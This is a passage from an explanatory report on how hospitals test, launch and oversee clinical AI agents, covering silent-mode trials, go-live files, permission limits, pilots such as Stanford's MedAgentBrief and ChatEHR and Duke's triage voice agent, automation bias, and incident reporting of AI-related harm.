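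With the agent's help, staff mostly agreed with one another but still got at least one grade wrong in about three out of four notes. They probably accepted many of the same suggestions, including wrong ones. Gallifant and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say their study could not distinguish better consistency from complacency. The notes also came from the older collection, on which the agent had performed best, so the study doesn't show how staff would cope with the higher error rate on live notes.

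Silent mode also limits the testing of agents that act, because the test stops at the first action that needs a response. If the software blocks a message to a patient, the hospital can't see how the agent would have handled the reply. A voice agent can't hold a phone call in silent mode at all. For these agents, a hospital has to rely more on simulated conversations before go-live and on a small, closely watched release afterwards.

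A silent trial also cannot measure whether patients do better. *AI as an intervention* (2025) suggests a partial remedy: measuring something close to the outcome that matters. For irAE-Agent, a hospital could record how many hours before the first dose of steroids the agent flagged an irAE. A long gap would mean the agent could speed up treatment, but only if doctors acted on the flag. The published silent trial did not assess time to treatment or any other patient outcome.

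People may also not use the tool. Becker's Hospital Review reported that Baptist Health South Florida dropped an AI "care navigator" that fewer than 100 patients a month were using. A silent trial would not have predicted such low use.

### The go-live file

A hospital therefore has to decide on incomplete evidence, and it helps to write down that evidence and the remaining risks. The Duke-Margolis white paper lists the documents that people who want to deploy a tool should submit for approval. These documents form a go-live file.

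| Part of the file | Illustrative entry for an agent that drafts discharge summaries |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Drafts summaries for adult medical inpatients; a physician edits and signs each one |
| Risks, by severity and likelihood | Another patient's diagnosis in the draft: severe but rare. A missing follow-up test: moderate and more common. Each entry names a safeguard |
| Local validation | Silent-mode results on the hospital's own notes, compared with summaries its physicians wrote |
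| Monitoring thresholds | Investigate if more than 5% of audited drafts omit a medication change; pause after any wrong-patient draft |
| Named owners | A physician for clinical use, an IT manager for the software, and one person who can order a pause |
| Plan for pausing | Physicians return to the old template, and the unit has cover for the extra hours |

Joyce and colleagues recommend that one team prepare the file and another review it, with no members in common if possible. The people who built or championed a tool usually want it launched, so they shouldn't be the only judges of its risks. The team preparing the file needs someone who knows the clinical work and someone who knows the software. A hospital that buys its agent still needs an internal owner for the technology. When an owner leaves, someone else has to take over. A change to the tool may require a new review.

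For each decision, Mass General Brigham's project team named who does the work, who is accountable for the result, who gives advice and who is informed. For the acceptable error rate, clinical informatics staff do the work, the governance board is accountable, and patient safety staff give advice.

The plan for pausing the agent is easy to neglect because nobody expects to need it. At the Stanford physician's estimate of 15 to 30 minutes per discharge summary, switching off a drafting agent on a unit that discharges 10 patients a day could require up to five more hours of physician time daily, minus the time physicians had spent correcting drafts. If physicians don't have that time, the hospital will be reluctant to pause the agent even when it should.

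The white paper draws on a workshop and conversations with health systems, developers and regulators. It offers no evidence that hospitals with such files harm fewer patients, and it leaves each hospital to set the numerical thresholds, which is the hard part. An F1 of 0.75 may be adequate for a biobank but far too low for triage, so a hospital should set the threshold again whenever the intended use changes.

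### Permissions and the rule for stopping

The most reliable safeguard is to prevent the agent from taking dangerous actions. An agent that drafts discharge summaries needs to read one patient's notes and save a draft, but it doesn't need to open other charts, place orders or message patients. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends giving an agent only the permissions its task requires and separating tools that read data from tools that change it. The software should block consequential actions by default and allow each one only after a person approves it.

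These limits are more reliable as permissions in the surrounding software than as instructions to the agent, because an LLM doesn't always follow instructions. The software enforces a permission whatever the LLM does. If it locks each session to one patient's identifier, for example, the agent can't open another patient's chart by mistake. The lock wouldn't stop the agent from reading another patient's note that someone had misfiled in the chart it has open.

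The pathology paper proposes that an agent should stop, mark the task as failed and call a human if information is missing, contradictory or out of date and the software can't repair it automatically. Suppose that a patient's allergy list is empty but the admission note mentions a severe reaction to penicillin. Under this rule, the physician would receive both entries and no summary until someone had resolved the contradiction. Otherwise, the LLM might choose one version and write a fluent summary around it.

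The rule works only for conflicts that the software can recognise. If the admission note also omits the allergy, the software finds no conflict and the agent continues with the wrong information. Like the one-hour limit on kidney tests, the rule can also stop the agent too often, because real records contain many small contradictions. Silent mode is a good time to count how often the agent would stop, because the hospital can adjust the rule before anyone depends on it.

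The paper also warns that an approval click is only "theater" if the reviewer lacks the time or information to challenge the agent. It suggests tracking approval rates, and says a step that people nearly always approve may be suitable for more automation. That seems risky without further checks, because a 99% approval rate could mean either that the agent is nearly always right or that the reviewers have stopped reading. A hospital could tell which by having a second clinician recheck a random sample of approved actions.

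### Release by unit and by task

*Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends following silent mode with a pilot in which people approve each action, the agent has limited permissions, and the hospital has tested its fallback. Full release comes only after the pilot. The paper is a conceptual review, and its examples are sketches of systems that nobody has deployed, but the sequence fits what some hospitals have done.

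A hospital can limit the pilot by place or by task. Stanford, for example, limited MedAgentBrief to one 24-bed unit. Limiting by place keeps the number of patients at risk small and lets the hospital compare the unit with others. But the first unit often has the keenest staff, who may check the output more carefully than colleagues elsewhere will.

Releasing an agent one task at a time limits the worst harm it can cause. The pathology paper suggests starting with simple jobs, such as retrieving a patient's history or watching a queue for delayed cases, and validating each new task separately. Mass General Brigham similarly planned to use irAE-Agent for a research registry first and possibly for patient care later. Good results on one task are weak evidence of how the agent will do on the next, because finding a side effect for a registry and deciding how urgently to treat it require different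 judgments.

Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina is extending a voice agent to all eight of its locations after a pilot in which the share of calls routed directly to triage nurses fell by nearly two-thirds (Hughes, 2026, *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*). This saves nurses a lot of time, but as with the drop in Polaris's escalations, it is safe only if the diverted callers didn't need a nurse. The institute could check this by reviewing a sample of their calls.

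The rollout also shows why the plan for pausing the agent has to expand as more sites start using it. If the agent has the same effect at the other sites, switching it off would nearly triple the share of calls that go directly to nurses at all eight locations at once. A hospital that had cut its triage staff by then could not handle the extra calls. Releasing the agent to a few sites at a time would let the hospital practice a pause while it still had enough nurses to take the calls.

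### A tool that Nebraska Medicine shelved

Sometimes the right decision is not to go live. *The pilot we killed* (Bruce, 2026) describes an AI tool that Nebraska Medicine piloted for its cancer registry, which records details such as the diagnosis, stage and treatment of each case. Nebraska Medicine ended the pilot after the tool's accuracy topped out near 80%.

Nebraska Medicine is willing to use AI. It has deployed more than 25 generative AI tools that it built itself, and releases about one a month, according to Gamble's *Inside Job*. Its staff score each proposal on strategic fit, effect on safety, speed and financial return, and the executive team votes on it. Michael Hasselberg, who leads the work, told Gamble that the tools mostly do back-office work, where a person can catch an error before it affects a patient. A cancer registry seems to fit that description well, so the fact that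 a person could review the output was evidently not enough to save the tool.

An accuracy of 80% would be a poor result. If 80% of records were right, a registrar would still have to check all of them to find the one in five that was wrong. If the figure refers to individual entries, the result is much worse, because a record with 10 entries would be completely correct only about 11% of the time, assuming the errors were independent. In both cases, checking could easily use up the time the tool saved, and any errors the registrar missed would end up in data that researchers rely on.

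But hospitals can't decide whether to go live from an accuracy figure alone. Mass General Brigham went ahead with irAE-Agent for the biobank even though the agent matched the reviewer on severity in only 62% of notes. It had evidence that staff worked faster with the agent and were slightly more accurate, partly because the quoted passages made each answer quick to check. An agent with 95% accuracy may not be worth using if staff have to reread the whole chart to find its errors, whereas 80% can be enough if they can spot the errors in seconds.

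## Studies of AI agents in clinical use

After go-live, a hospital can observe things it cannot observe in silent mode, such as how carefully staff check an agent's work and what happens to the patients. Few hospitals have published such observations, though Stanford has released detailed figures on two of its own systems. For most other deployments, the public evidence comes from news reports and suppliers' announcements, which usually give the hours saved but seldom the errors.

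### Ten weeks of MedAgentBrief

Stanford ran MedAgentBrief, its agent for drafting discharge summaries, on one medical unit from August 1 to October 11, 2025. The main paper on the pilot, *Physician reported safety outcomes AI generated hospital course* (2026), describes a single-arm study, with no comparison group of patients without the tool. The agent only drafted summaries, and it wrote a new version for each patient every night, so 384 discharges produced 1,274 drafts. The unit's 11 physicians used the agent's text in 219 of the 384 final summaries (57%).

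The pilot's main safety measure was physicians' ratings of potential harm. The physicians rated only 100 of these drafts and found no potential for harm in 88. Stanford Report gives 21 drafts with potential for mild harm, which would bring the total to 110, but a shorter abstract on the pilot, *MedAgentBrief*, lists 11.

The rated drafts were not a random sample. Physicians rated 40% of the drafts they used (88 of 219) but only 7% of those they left unused (12 of 165). If they tended to leave the worst drafts unused, the ratings would miss many of them. Of the 100 rated drafts, 12 had some potential for harm. Assuming that the rated drafts in each group were typical of that group, the share across all 384 discharges would be roughly 8% if physicians used all 12 of these drafts and 43% if they used none of them. Both extremes are unlikely, but the true share could be well above the 12% in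 the sample.

The study also relied on physicians to notice errors in drafts they were using to save effort, so any error they overlooked would not have been counted. None of the listed outcomes covered the period after patients went home, when a missing follow-up test might take weeks to cause harm. The pilot therefore did not measure how often a summary left out something urgent.

Most of the omissions that physicians noticed involved plans for stable chronic conditions, uncertainty about the diagnosis, or details that the draft mentioned but underplayed, according to the paper as quoted by TechTarget. Leaving out diagnostic uncertainty is probably the most dangerous of these, because an outpatient doctor may treat a tentative diagnosis as settled. The researchers add that physicians could identify the omissions on review and that none changed an immediate decision about care, but physicians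 could hardly have reported omissions they missed.

Some physicians also overestimated how much time the tool saved them. The median time per summary fell from 10.7 minutes to 7.8, which could be due to chance, and two of the seven physicians with earlier data took longer than before. Yet nearly a third estimated that they saved more than 15 minutes per summary, which is longer than the median summary had taken without the tool. The physicians' burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale of 0 to 4, so the drafts seem to have made the work feel easier. Physicians who misjudge their time by this much may also misjudge how thoroughly they check a draft.

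Omissions in 25% of drafts are hard to judge without a comparison, because physicians leave things out too. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) provides a comparison from past records. In this University of California, San Francisco study, 22 physicians judged AI and human narratives for 100 randomly selected hospital stays without knowing which was which. The two were comparable overall, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*. The AI narratives had more errors, though with low potential for harm. All the stays lasted three to six days, and an agent has more chances to leave something out of the summary of a longer stay.

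MedAgentBrief stayed in routine use for six months after the pilot. At the pilot's pace, that would be nearly 1,000 more discharges, but Stanford Report gives no safety results for them. The unit's patients were also less seriously ill than those on a typical ward, so the pilot is weak evidence of how the agent would perform for someone who has just left intensive care.

### ChatEHR at Stanford

*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a Stanford platform that lets staff ask questions about a patient's whole record from inside the EHR. Its chat window is closer to a chatbot than an agent, since a person has to request each answer. The platform also runs seven "automations", which go through many records on a schedule or after a trigger and flag patients for staff to consider.

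On September 9, 2025, after a pilot with 150 users, Stanford opened the chat window to about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians. It asked them to watch a training video that stressed the need to verify answers, and 1,075 watched it and became routine users. By December 1 they had held 16,427 conversations, in which the software produced 23,633 responses.

To find errors, Stanford let users rate each response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Only about 5% of users did, and a third of their ratings were negative. The researchers also sampled 10% of conversations and used software to compare each claim in a summary with the patient's record. On average, each of the 719 summaries checked had 2.33 claims that the record didn't support. Of these, 0.73 were hallucinations, which had no basis in the record, and 1.60 were inaccuracies, which contradicted it. Half of the summaries had at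 most one unsupported claim.

Summaries made up about 30% of the responses, so at these rates ChatEHR wrote some 7,100 of them in 12 weeks, with about 16,500 unsupported claims. Many of these claims were probably harmless. People who reviewed errors from the pilot by hand mostly found events in the wrong order, confused laboratory values, actions credited to the wrong person, and mistakes about the overall plan, such as describing a heart workup when the doctors were investigating the lungs. An average per summary gives a wrong potassium value, which could lead to a dangerous prescription, the same weight as a wrong name for the doctor who ordered the test, which hardly matters.

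These rates look far worse than MedAgentBrief's, where physicians reported hallucinations in only 2% of drafts. Some of the gap must come from the tools, since MedAgentBrief covers a single hospital stay and checks its own drafts, whereas ChatEHR may draw on several years of records. But the gap is so wide that the way errors were detected probably explains part of it. Software that checks every claim finds many more errors than a busy physician, who notices the ones that stand out. The software may also wrongly flag a true statement when it fails to find the passage that supports it.

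Clinicians agreed with 81% of the flags from one automation, which looks for patients who may be suitable for hospice care, and with 77.9% from another, which looks for surgical patients who might benefit from joint care by a medical team. These percentages measure how often a flag is useful, but not how many suitable patients the software missed, because nobody gives feedback on a patient who was never flagged. Stanford accepts many false alarms from a third automation, which screens for infections after surgery, in order to miss fewer cases. It expects only about 10% of those flags to be real infections.

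The automation that most directly affects safety has no performance figure. It looks for patients who are well enough to move from the main hospital to a lower-acuity unit, where Stanford also piloted MedAgentBrief. The unit receives about 1,700 transfers a year, and the software spares staff from reviewing roughly 120 charts a day. Stanford launched the software before it began collecting clinicians' feedback consistently. An urgent error would be selecting a patient who was too sick to move. Stanford could look for such cases by counting how many transferred patients had to return to the main hospital within a day or two.

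A count of an agent's errors leaves out any harm it prevents. One ChatEHR user described a lymph node biopsy that pathologists could not classify after almost 70 stains. ChatEHR found an earlier diagnosis from another institution, which led the pathologists to a definite answer. A hospital that switched the tool off because of its error rate would lose this kind of benefit, though one user's account is not enough to tell how common such cases are.

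### Advocate Health and ECU Health

Much less evidence is available for the agents at Advocate Health and ECU Health. Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* (2026) confirms that Advocate's pharmacy and infusion agents are live but gives no safety results. In the pharmacy, a missed urgent case might be a summary that omits a drug with a dangerous interaction with the new order.

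HLTH doesn't report how many summaries ECU Health's claim of no hallucinations is based on, or how ECU checked for hallucinations. The same article says the transfer agent saves about 20 hours of chart review a week, but Epic attributes that saving to the summaries for discharge rounds, which ECU uses at all nine of its hospitals. If each summary saves 10 minutes, 20 hours would mean about 120 summaries a week, but it isn't clear which agent wrote them.

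How ECU checked for hallucinations matters more than the number it reported. The transfer agent saves time because nurses no longer have to read the chart, but a nurse who hasn't read the chart can't tell whether the summary invented something. If ECU relied on nurses' complaints, "no hallucinations" could mean only that nobody was able to notice one. Stanford's finding of no potential for severe harm is a more modest claim, but readers know that it is based on 100 rated drafts and who rated them.

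A study of similar summaries suggests that a hospital would find some errors if it asked physicians to review its summaries. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, 10 physicians wrote 147 sets of comments on summaries from a tool that was then spreading across the United States. Most of the comments were positive, but inaccuracies were common, and physicians reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. One summary changed a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, from "moderate" to "severe", an error that could start a discussion about replacing the valve.

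ECU also shortened its discharge-planning agent's summaries soon after launch because users found them too long, and satisfaction improved a good deal. HLTH does not report whether anyone checked what the shorter summaries left out. A change like this also weakens the earlier evidence, which comes from a version of the agent no longer in use.

### The call agent at Duke Cancer Institute

Duke's voice agent, Sage from Ellipsis Health, has more freedom than any of these because it talks to patients directly. It answers calls, collects information and filters out non-clinical requests. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload* that the share of calls going directly to triage nurses fell from 75% to 26% in the pilot, which matches the drop of nearly two-thirds that Hughes reported. The agent is expected to save 7,200 hours of triage staff time a year.

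Yesil gives no count of urgent calls that the agent missed. His example of a symptom it has to catch is a low-grade fever, which is usually minor but can be the first sign of a life-threatening infection in a patient on chemotherapy. A caller might mention the fever in passing while asking to move an appointment, and an agent that sorted calls by their main purpose would treat the call as scheduling.

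If each diverted call saves a nurse 10 minutes, the projected saving of 7,200 hours a year corresponds to about 43,000 calls. If the agent missed an urgent problem in one in 1,000 of those calls, about 43 patients a year would wait for help they needed at once. The true number could be zero or several hundred, and the drop from 75% to 26% would be the same in either case.

Duke would need to measure how long urgent callers wait to speak to a nurse, as well as the share who never do, because a call that no longer goes directly to a nurse may still reach one after the agent has taken down the details. The agent might well shorten that wait. When most calls went to nurses, a patient with a fever could have been waiting behind several people asking about appointments.

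The agent's duties may also grow. Ellipsis Health said in an April 2026 announcement with Clearstep, which makes triage software, that Sage could now assess symptoms in real time, though the announcement does not mention Duke. A hospital that added this function would need new evidence, because a pilot in which the agent mostly sorted calls doesn't test how well it assesses symptoms such as chest pain.

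Each of these deployments could miss an urgent case in its own way, but none of the reported results measure such misses.

| Agent | What an urgent miss could look like | What the reported results measure |
|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBrief | The summary omits a test result that needs action within days | Physicians' ratings of 100 drafts |
| ChatEHR's transfer screening | A patient moves to a unit that can't treat their condition | Transfers, staff time and revenue |
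| Advocate's pharmacy agent | The summary omits a drug that interacts with the new order | Lighter workload, without figures |
| ECU's transfer agent | The summary hides signs that a patient is getting worse | Hours saved and hallucinations, by an unstated method |
| Duke's call agent | A feverish chemotherapy patient waits as a routine caller | Share of calls sent directly to nurses |

### The case for human review

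Most of these agents rely on human review as their main safeguard, with good reason. *Agentic AI in medicine* notes that LLM-drafted replies to patients occasionally contain content that could cause harm if sent unedited. A reviewer may also know things that aren't in the record. For example, a physician who saw the patient that morning can tell that a draft describes someone much healthier.

There is some evidence that reviewers don't approve everything they see. ChatEHR's users disagreed with about one in five of the hospice and surgical flags, so at least some were reading critically. In the stroke study by Yan and colleagues, physicians who had the software's advice chose the right treatment more often than the software alone did on a different set of patients. If the two sets were about equally difficult, the physicians must have rejected some of the bad advice.

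The main objection is that staff check an agent's output less carefully as they come to trust it and have more of it to review. Shah and colleagues identify automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output unchecked, as a risk of ChatEHR. The randomized study of irAE-Agent is consistent with this concern. Staff who saw the agent's suggestions agreed far more with one another but still got at least one severity grade wrong in most notes.

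Agreement alone doesn't prove automation bias, because people also agree when they are all right. A cleaner test would look at the notes on which the agent was wrong and compare two groups of staff:

effect = share who gave the agent's wrong answer after seeing it − share who gave the same wrong answer without seeing it

If 30% of staff chose the agent's wrong grade after seeing it and 10% chose the same grade without seeing it, the agent would have misled about one person in five. The 10% is subtracted because some notes are confusing enough that people would make the same mistake unaided.

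### Trust, volume and what gets through

Use of AI drafts can grow very quickly. Nurses at UNC Health in North Carolina began using them for end-of-shift notes on two units in August 2024 and have since produced more than a million, according to Epic's *Nurses save time and keep families connected using AI*. Epic puts the time saved at more than 28,000 hours, or about 1.7 minutes per note, and says nurses finish these notes more than 55% faster. If that means 55% less time, a nurse spends under a minute and a half reading, correcting and signing the note for a whole shift, or about three minutes if it means a 55% higher pace.

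Either may be enough for someone who has just worked the shift and remembers it. It would be very little for a person who had to check each statement against the chart. The number of serious errors that end up in the record depends on three things:

errors that get through = drafts × share with a serious error × (1 − share of errors caught)

A more accurate model can let more errors into the record if it leads nurses to check its drafts less carefully. Suppose that 1% of a million drafts contain a serious error and that nurses catch 95% of these errors, so 500 get through. If nurses come to trust the drafts and catch only 80%, 2,000 get through. If a better model halves the error rate to 0.5% but nurses relax as a result and catch only 80%, 1,000 errors get through, twice the original number.

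These numbers are invented, and different ones could reverse the result. If the catch rate had slipped only to 92%, the better model would have let through 400 errors instead of 500. So the disagreement about human review is largely about how fast attention falls compared with the error rate. The results from Stanford, Advocate, ECU and Duke don't include a catch rate, so they don't show how it changed over time.

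Omissions are also harder for a reviewer to catch than invented details. A reviewer can check an invented procedure by looking for it in the chart, which MedAgentBrief's citations make quick, but to notice an omission they must already know what should be there. April Liang, a physician and one of the pilot's researchers, told Stanford Report that the drafts helped most with complex patients she met shortly before discharge. One draft highlighted a patient's anaemia, which she said she had not been fully aware of. Physicians in that position are also the least able to notice what a draft has left out.

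Hospitals can make better use of their existing reviews of agent-drafted summaries. A physician could start with the parts where an omission would be dangerous, such as medication changes and pending tests, and check them against the record's own lists instead of relying on the draft. Shah and colleagues recommend recording when users agree with the software as well as when they override it. Hospitals could use these records and rechecks of a random sample to tell whether reviewers are paying less attention or the agent has improved.

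### SYMPHONY and the value of a comparison group

None of the deployments above can show whether patients fared better or worse than they would have without the agent. SYMPHONY, a national consortium led by the Duke Clinical Research Institute, may be able to show this. It will test agentic AI tools for cardiovascular care, particularly for people with heart failure, according to Duke University School of Medicine's *DCRI to Lead National Consortium to Advance Safe, Scalable AI*.

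Heart failure shows why a comparison is necessary, because many patients return to hospital soon after discharge however good their care is. Suppose that 220 of 1,000 patients whose care involved an agent were readmitted within 30 days. That number alone can't show whether the agent did harm. If 200 of 1,000 similar patients without the agent were also readmitted, most of the readmissions had nothing to do with the agent, but researchers would still need to find out whether it caused the extra 20.

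Even then, 1,000 patients in each group would be too few to show whether readmissions had increased. The difference is two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6 points fewer readmissions to 5.6 points more. With 10,000 patients in each group and the same rates, the interval would run from 0.9 to 3.1 points more, which would be good evidence of harm. A single hospital would struggle to recruit that many patients, so a consortium has a large advantage.

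Random assignment would make the comparison much stronger. If doctors choose who gets the agent, they may pick healthier or more organised patients, and the agent will look safer than it is. But if the same staff treat both groups, a nurse who learns from the agent to ask about swollen ankles will probably ask everyone, which makes the groups more alike. A trial can avoid this by randomly assigning whole clinics instead of individual patients, though it then needs more patients, because people at one clinic tend to have similar results.

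A comparison group also helps when some events go unrecorded. If staff record half of all events in both groups, the counts are too low but the ratio between them is still right. The ratio becomes wrong if the agent changes the share of events that staff record. For example, if each group had 100 events and staff recorded 50 in ordinary care and 70 among patients whom an agent calls every week, the agent would seem to have caused 40% more events when it had only found more of them. Outcomes that hospitals record in the same way for everyone, such as deaths and readmissions, are less prone to this problem.

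Duke is also planning a much smaller randomized trial for people with lung cancer. Duke Health's *Virtual agent feasibility in oncology patients* describes a pilot in which either a virtual agent or a human teaches patients by phone to use devices that measure their weight and vital signs at home. Each patient takes part for three days, which is long enough to learn whether people can follow the virtual agent's instructions but far too short to detect most harm.

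A cheaper study could use the rollout of Duke's call agent. The cancer institute could introduce the agent at its eight locations in random order, and researchers could compare emergency admissions for infection among chemotherapy patients at locations with the agent and those still waiting for it. With so few locations, researchers could detect only a large difference, but the comparison would directly measure whether feverish patients were reaching a nurse in time.

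## Incident reports and the attribution of harm to software

A comparison group can show that an agent raised the rate of harm, but hospitals rarely have one. They usually learn of a particular injury or close call from an incident report, a short account that a staff member files in the hospital's safety reporting system. The hospital can learn about its software from the report only if someone notices that an agent was involved, records it, and works out how much the agent contributed to the event.

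### From the nurse's report to a cause

Suppose a nurse finds that a patient just transferred from another ward missed two doses of an anti-seizure drug. The drug was missing from the transfer summary, which an agent had drafted. The nurse files an incident report describing a medication missing from a handover.

The incident report may omit the agent's role because the nurse may not know that software drafted the summary. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Nicoleta Economou, who directs AI evaluation and governance at Duke Health, says that patients and frontline staff may not know when AI is influencing care. Raj Ratwani, who leads a human factors centre at MedStar Health, adds that staff who do notice a problem may attribute it to something else.

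Patients and families often notice harm early, but Joyce and colleagues point out that they seldom see the AI tools a hospital uses. They may still see the errors those tools make. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a patient in England who was wrongly told that they had demyelination, the nerve damage behind multiple sclerosis. The test result had read "null demyelination", but an AI scribe, software that turns a consultation into a written note, had left out "null". A patient who didn't know about the scribe would probably complain about the doctor.

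Reporting forms are another obstacle. England's national reporting system files AI incidents only as generic "IT issues", according to RLDatix's *AI and Patient Safety*, so anyone looking for agent errors would have to search the whole category. Sometimes the form doesn't list the product. HSJ (2026), a British health service journal, looked for 23 registered suppliers of AI voice tools on the website of the Yellow Card scheme, which people use to report problems with medical devices to the UK regulator, and found only three. The regulator added the other 20 after HSJ asked about them. It said people could have used a separate form, but a nurse at the end of a shift might well have given up.

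If the nurse's report does arrive, under "medication omission", a reviewer opens the chart and finds a summary with a physician's signature on it. The obvious response is to find that the physician failed to check the summary and to recommend a reminder to check more carefully. That finding is true but incomplete, because the agent can make the same omission for another physician the next day. Fortune (2025) reported a similar British case, in which an AI tool put a false diagnosis into a patient's record. The rules require a clinician to review the output of such tools first, and the practice apparently failed to correct the errors. An investigator could truthfully blame the practice without ever asking why the software produced a false diagnosis.

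Fear of blame can also prevent reports, since the physician who signed a faulty summary would be reporting their own mistake. ECRI, an American patient safety nonprofit, ranked unrecognised and unreported harm fifth and a culture of blame eighth on its list of patient safety concerns for 2026.

If the hospital kept only the signed summary, a reviewer who suspects the agent cannot tell whether it left the drug out or the physician deleted it. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, propose a review process modelled on the conferences at which surgeons discuss deaths and complications without assigning blame. Frontline staff would record the clinical facts, what the software produced, and what a safe output would have been. Investigators would then add the model version, the logs and the source of the data. If the logs were missing, they would continue the review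 and record the absence as a weakness to fix. That seems right, because a supplier may update the model before anyone starts investigating, and a hospital that waited for complete evidence would review very few cases.

### Duke Health's AI flag

Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, has tried to close several of these gaps without building a second reporting system. In the process Joyce and colleagues describe, staff can use a flag on the ordinary safety report form to show that AI was involved. An AI clinical reviewer and a central monitor from the AI governance team join the usual safety review of flagged reports. Every AI tool also has a named clinical owner and a named model owner, who help find the root cause and then carry out the fix. The clinical reviewer records the severity, the cause, the steps taken and the potential for harm, even when no harm occurred. Serious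 events go to AI governance leaders. Complaints that aren't safety events, such as a confusing screen, go into a separate repository.

In the nurse's case, the AI clinical reviewer could ask for the agent's draft and compare it with the signed summary. The model owner could then search other transfer summaries for the same missing drug. That search may be the most valuable step, because an ordinary review of one patient's missed doses would probably cover only that patient. Economou warns that an AI error can recur across many patients and clinicians before anyone recognises it.

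The flag still depends on the nurse knowing that an agent was involved. Ratwani calls MedStar's similar mechanism "a weak solution" that won't catch much, according to Healthcare Innovation, and MedStar is also working towards regular testing of its AI tools. A hospital could reduce the problem by automatically flagging any report about a patient for whom an agent has done some work. If an agent drafts every discharge summary, that would flag many reports, most of them about falls and other events unrelated to software. But a reviewer can dismiss those in seconds, and without automatic flags could miss the relevant ones.

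Duke also follows the reports on dashboards, which break down issues, safety events and serious safety events by severity, tool and location. The counts are normalised, which means that the hospital adjusts them for a measure of size or use. One way to do this is:

events per 1,000 exposures = 1,000 × events ÷ exposures

Suppose one ward reports six events from 3,000 agent-drafted summaries and another reports three from 500. The first ward reports twice as many events, but its rate is two per 1,000 summaries, compared with six for the second. Joyce and colleagues don't say which denominator Duke uses, and the choice can change the rate substantially. In the Stanford pilot of MedAgentBrief, a rate per discharge would have been more than three times the rate per draft. Normalising also can't correct for differences in reporting. If one ward trains its nurses to use the flag, its rate will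 go up even though its patients are no less safe.

### ECRI's reporting network

A hospital that finds one strange omission can't tell whether other hospitals using the same product have seen it. In August 2026, ECRI extended its Problem Reporting Network, a free and confidential service that has collected reports of faulty medical technology since 1972, to cover errors and near misses involving AI. Anyone working in health care can report a wrong output or unsafe behaviour, whether or not it reached a patient. ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate each report and tell the sender the results. If they find a safety risk, ECRI issues a hazard report to manufacturers, health care providers and regulators.

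ECRI also runs a patient safety organization, a federally certified body that collects and analyses safety reports from hospitals, and has gathered more than eight million of them. ECRI says health care still has no central mechanism for tracking how often AI tools produce wrong outputs, or how often those outputs reach a patient. The extended network can't supply those rates either, because people choose what to report and ECRI doesn't know how often they use each tool. But it could connect cases from different hospitals. If three hospitals report the same omission in the week after a supplier's update, they have evidence that the update caused it, which none of them would have alone.

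ECRI published a small survey with the announcement. Of the 124 respondents, most of whom lead work on quality, safety, risk or compliance, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. "Unsure" was the most common answer, which is striking because most respondents' jobs involve knowing about such errors. Nine percent, about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is too small to give a rate for American hospitals, and nobody checked whether the outputs were wrong.

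### How reviewers judge the software's part

Once the reviewer has the evidence, four questions help to sort out what the agent contributed:

- Did its output or action depart from what the hospital intended?
- Would the event have happened without it?
- Could the person checking its work have caught the error?
- Did staffing or the design of the system make the error more likely, or harder to catch?

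An incident often implicates several people and systems. Mui and colleagues reject blaming either the software or the clinician entirely. They trace the risk from the patient's data through the software's output, its display on screen and the clinician's interpretation to the resulting action. They then classify the event by its trigger, mechanism, effect on care and corrective action.

In one of the paper's examples, an AI tool recommends an antibiotic for an older patient with a urinary infection who takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect and can cause bleeding. The trigger is the choice of an antibiotic for someone on warfarin, the mechanism is the tool's failure to recognise the interaction, and the effect on care is an unsafe recommendation. As corrective action, the paper proposes an automatic interaction check that doesn't depend on the AI, a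 prompt to monitor the patient's clotting, and a pharmacist's review of risky combinations.

This is more informative than the codes regulators use for device problems. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted American reports using an international list with 27 top-level categories, one of which covers all software problems. An invented diagnosis and an alert that never arrived could therefore get the same top-level code.

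There is little evidence that Mui and colleagues' classification works. Two clinicians applied it to five illustrative cases and agreed on all 20 classifications, but the cases were clear-cut and the clinicians have the same initials as two of the paper's authors. The scheme also has no field for whether the event would have happened anyway, which is usually the hardest thing to establish.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes 12 safety reports that staff filed over 10 weeks, seven on patients whose clinicians had an AI tool's advice and five on patients whose clinicians did not. Independent reviewers judged whether the tool had contributed to the harm in each case or could have reduced it. They found no report in which its suggestions had created a new risk, and three in which it had failed to prevent harm. One patient who died was a young adult with chest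 pain and a fast heartbeat. The tool had run during that visit without showing the clinician its output, and it had raised several red alerts about the heart and lungs. The reviewers could therefore see which alerts the clinician would have received, but they could only guess whether the clinician would have acted on them.

Seven of the 12 reports came from the AI group and five from the other group, which is very little evidence that the tool made a difference. If it made none and the two groups were the same size, at least seven of the reports would fall in the AI group about 39% of the time.

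### A blood thinner missing from a discharge summary

In a hypothetical case, a patient takes a blood thinner to lower the risk of stroke from an irregular heartbeat. Doctors stop the drug before a procedure and plan to restart it when the patient goes home. An agent drafts the discharge summary but leaves the drug out, and a physician signs the summary.

In one version, a pharmacist compares the summary with the list of drugs the patient took before admission, notices that one is missing and phones the physician, who corrects the summary before the patient leaves. In the other, no pharmacist is on duty. The patient goes home without the drug and three weeks later has a stroke caused by a clot.

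| Question | The pharmacist catches it | The patient has a clot |
|---|---|---|
| Did the draft depart from what the hospital intended? | Yes, if the saved draft lacks the drug | Yes, on the same evidence |
| Would it have happened without the agent? | A physician writing alone might also have forgotten the drug | The same doubt, and the clot might have formed even with the drug |
| Could the physician have caught it? | Yes, by making the comparison the pharmacist made | Yes, but nobody made it |
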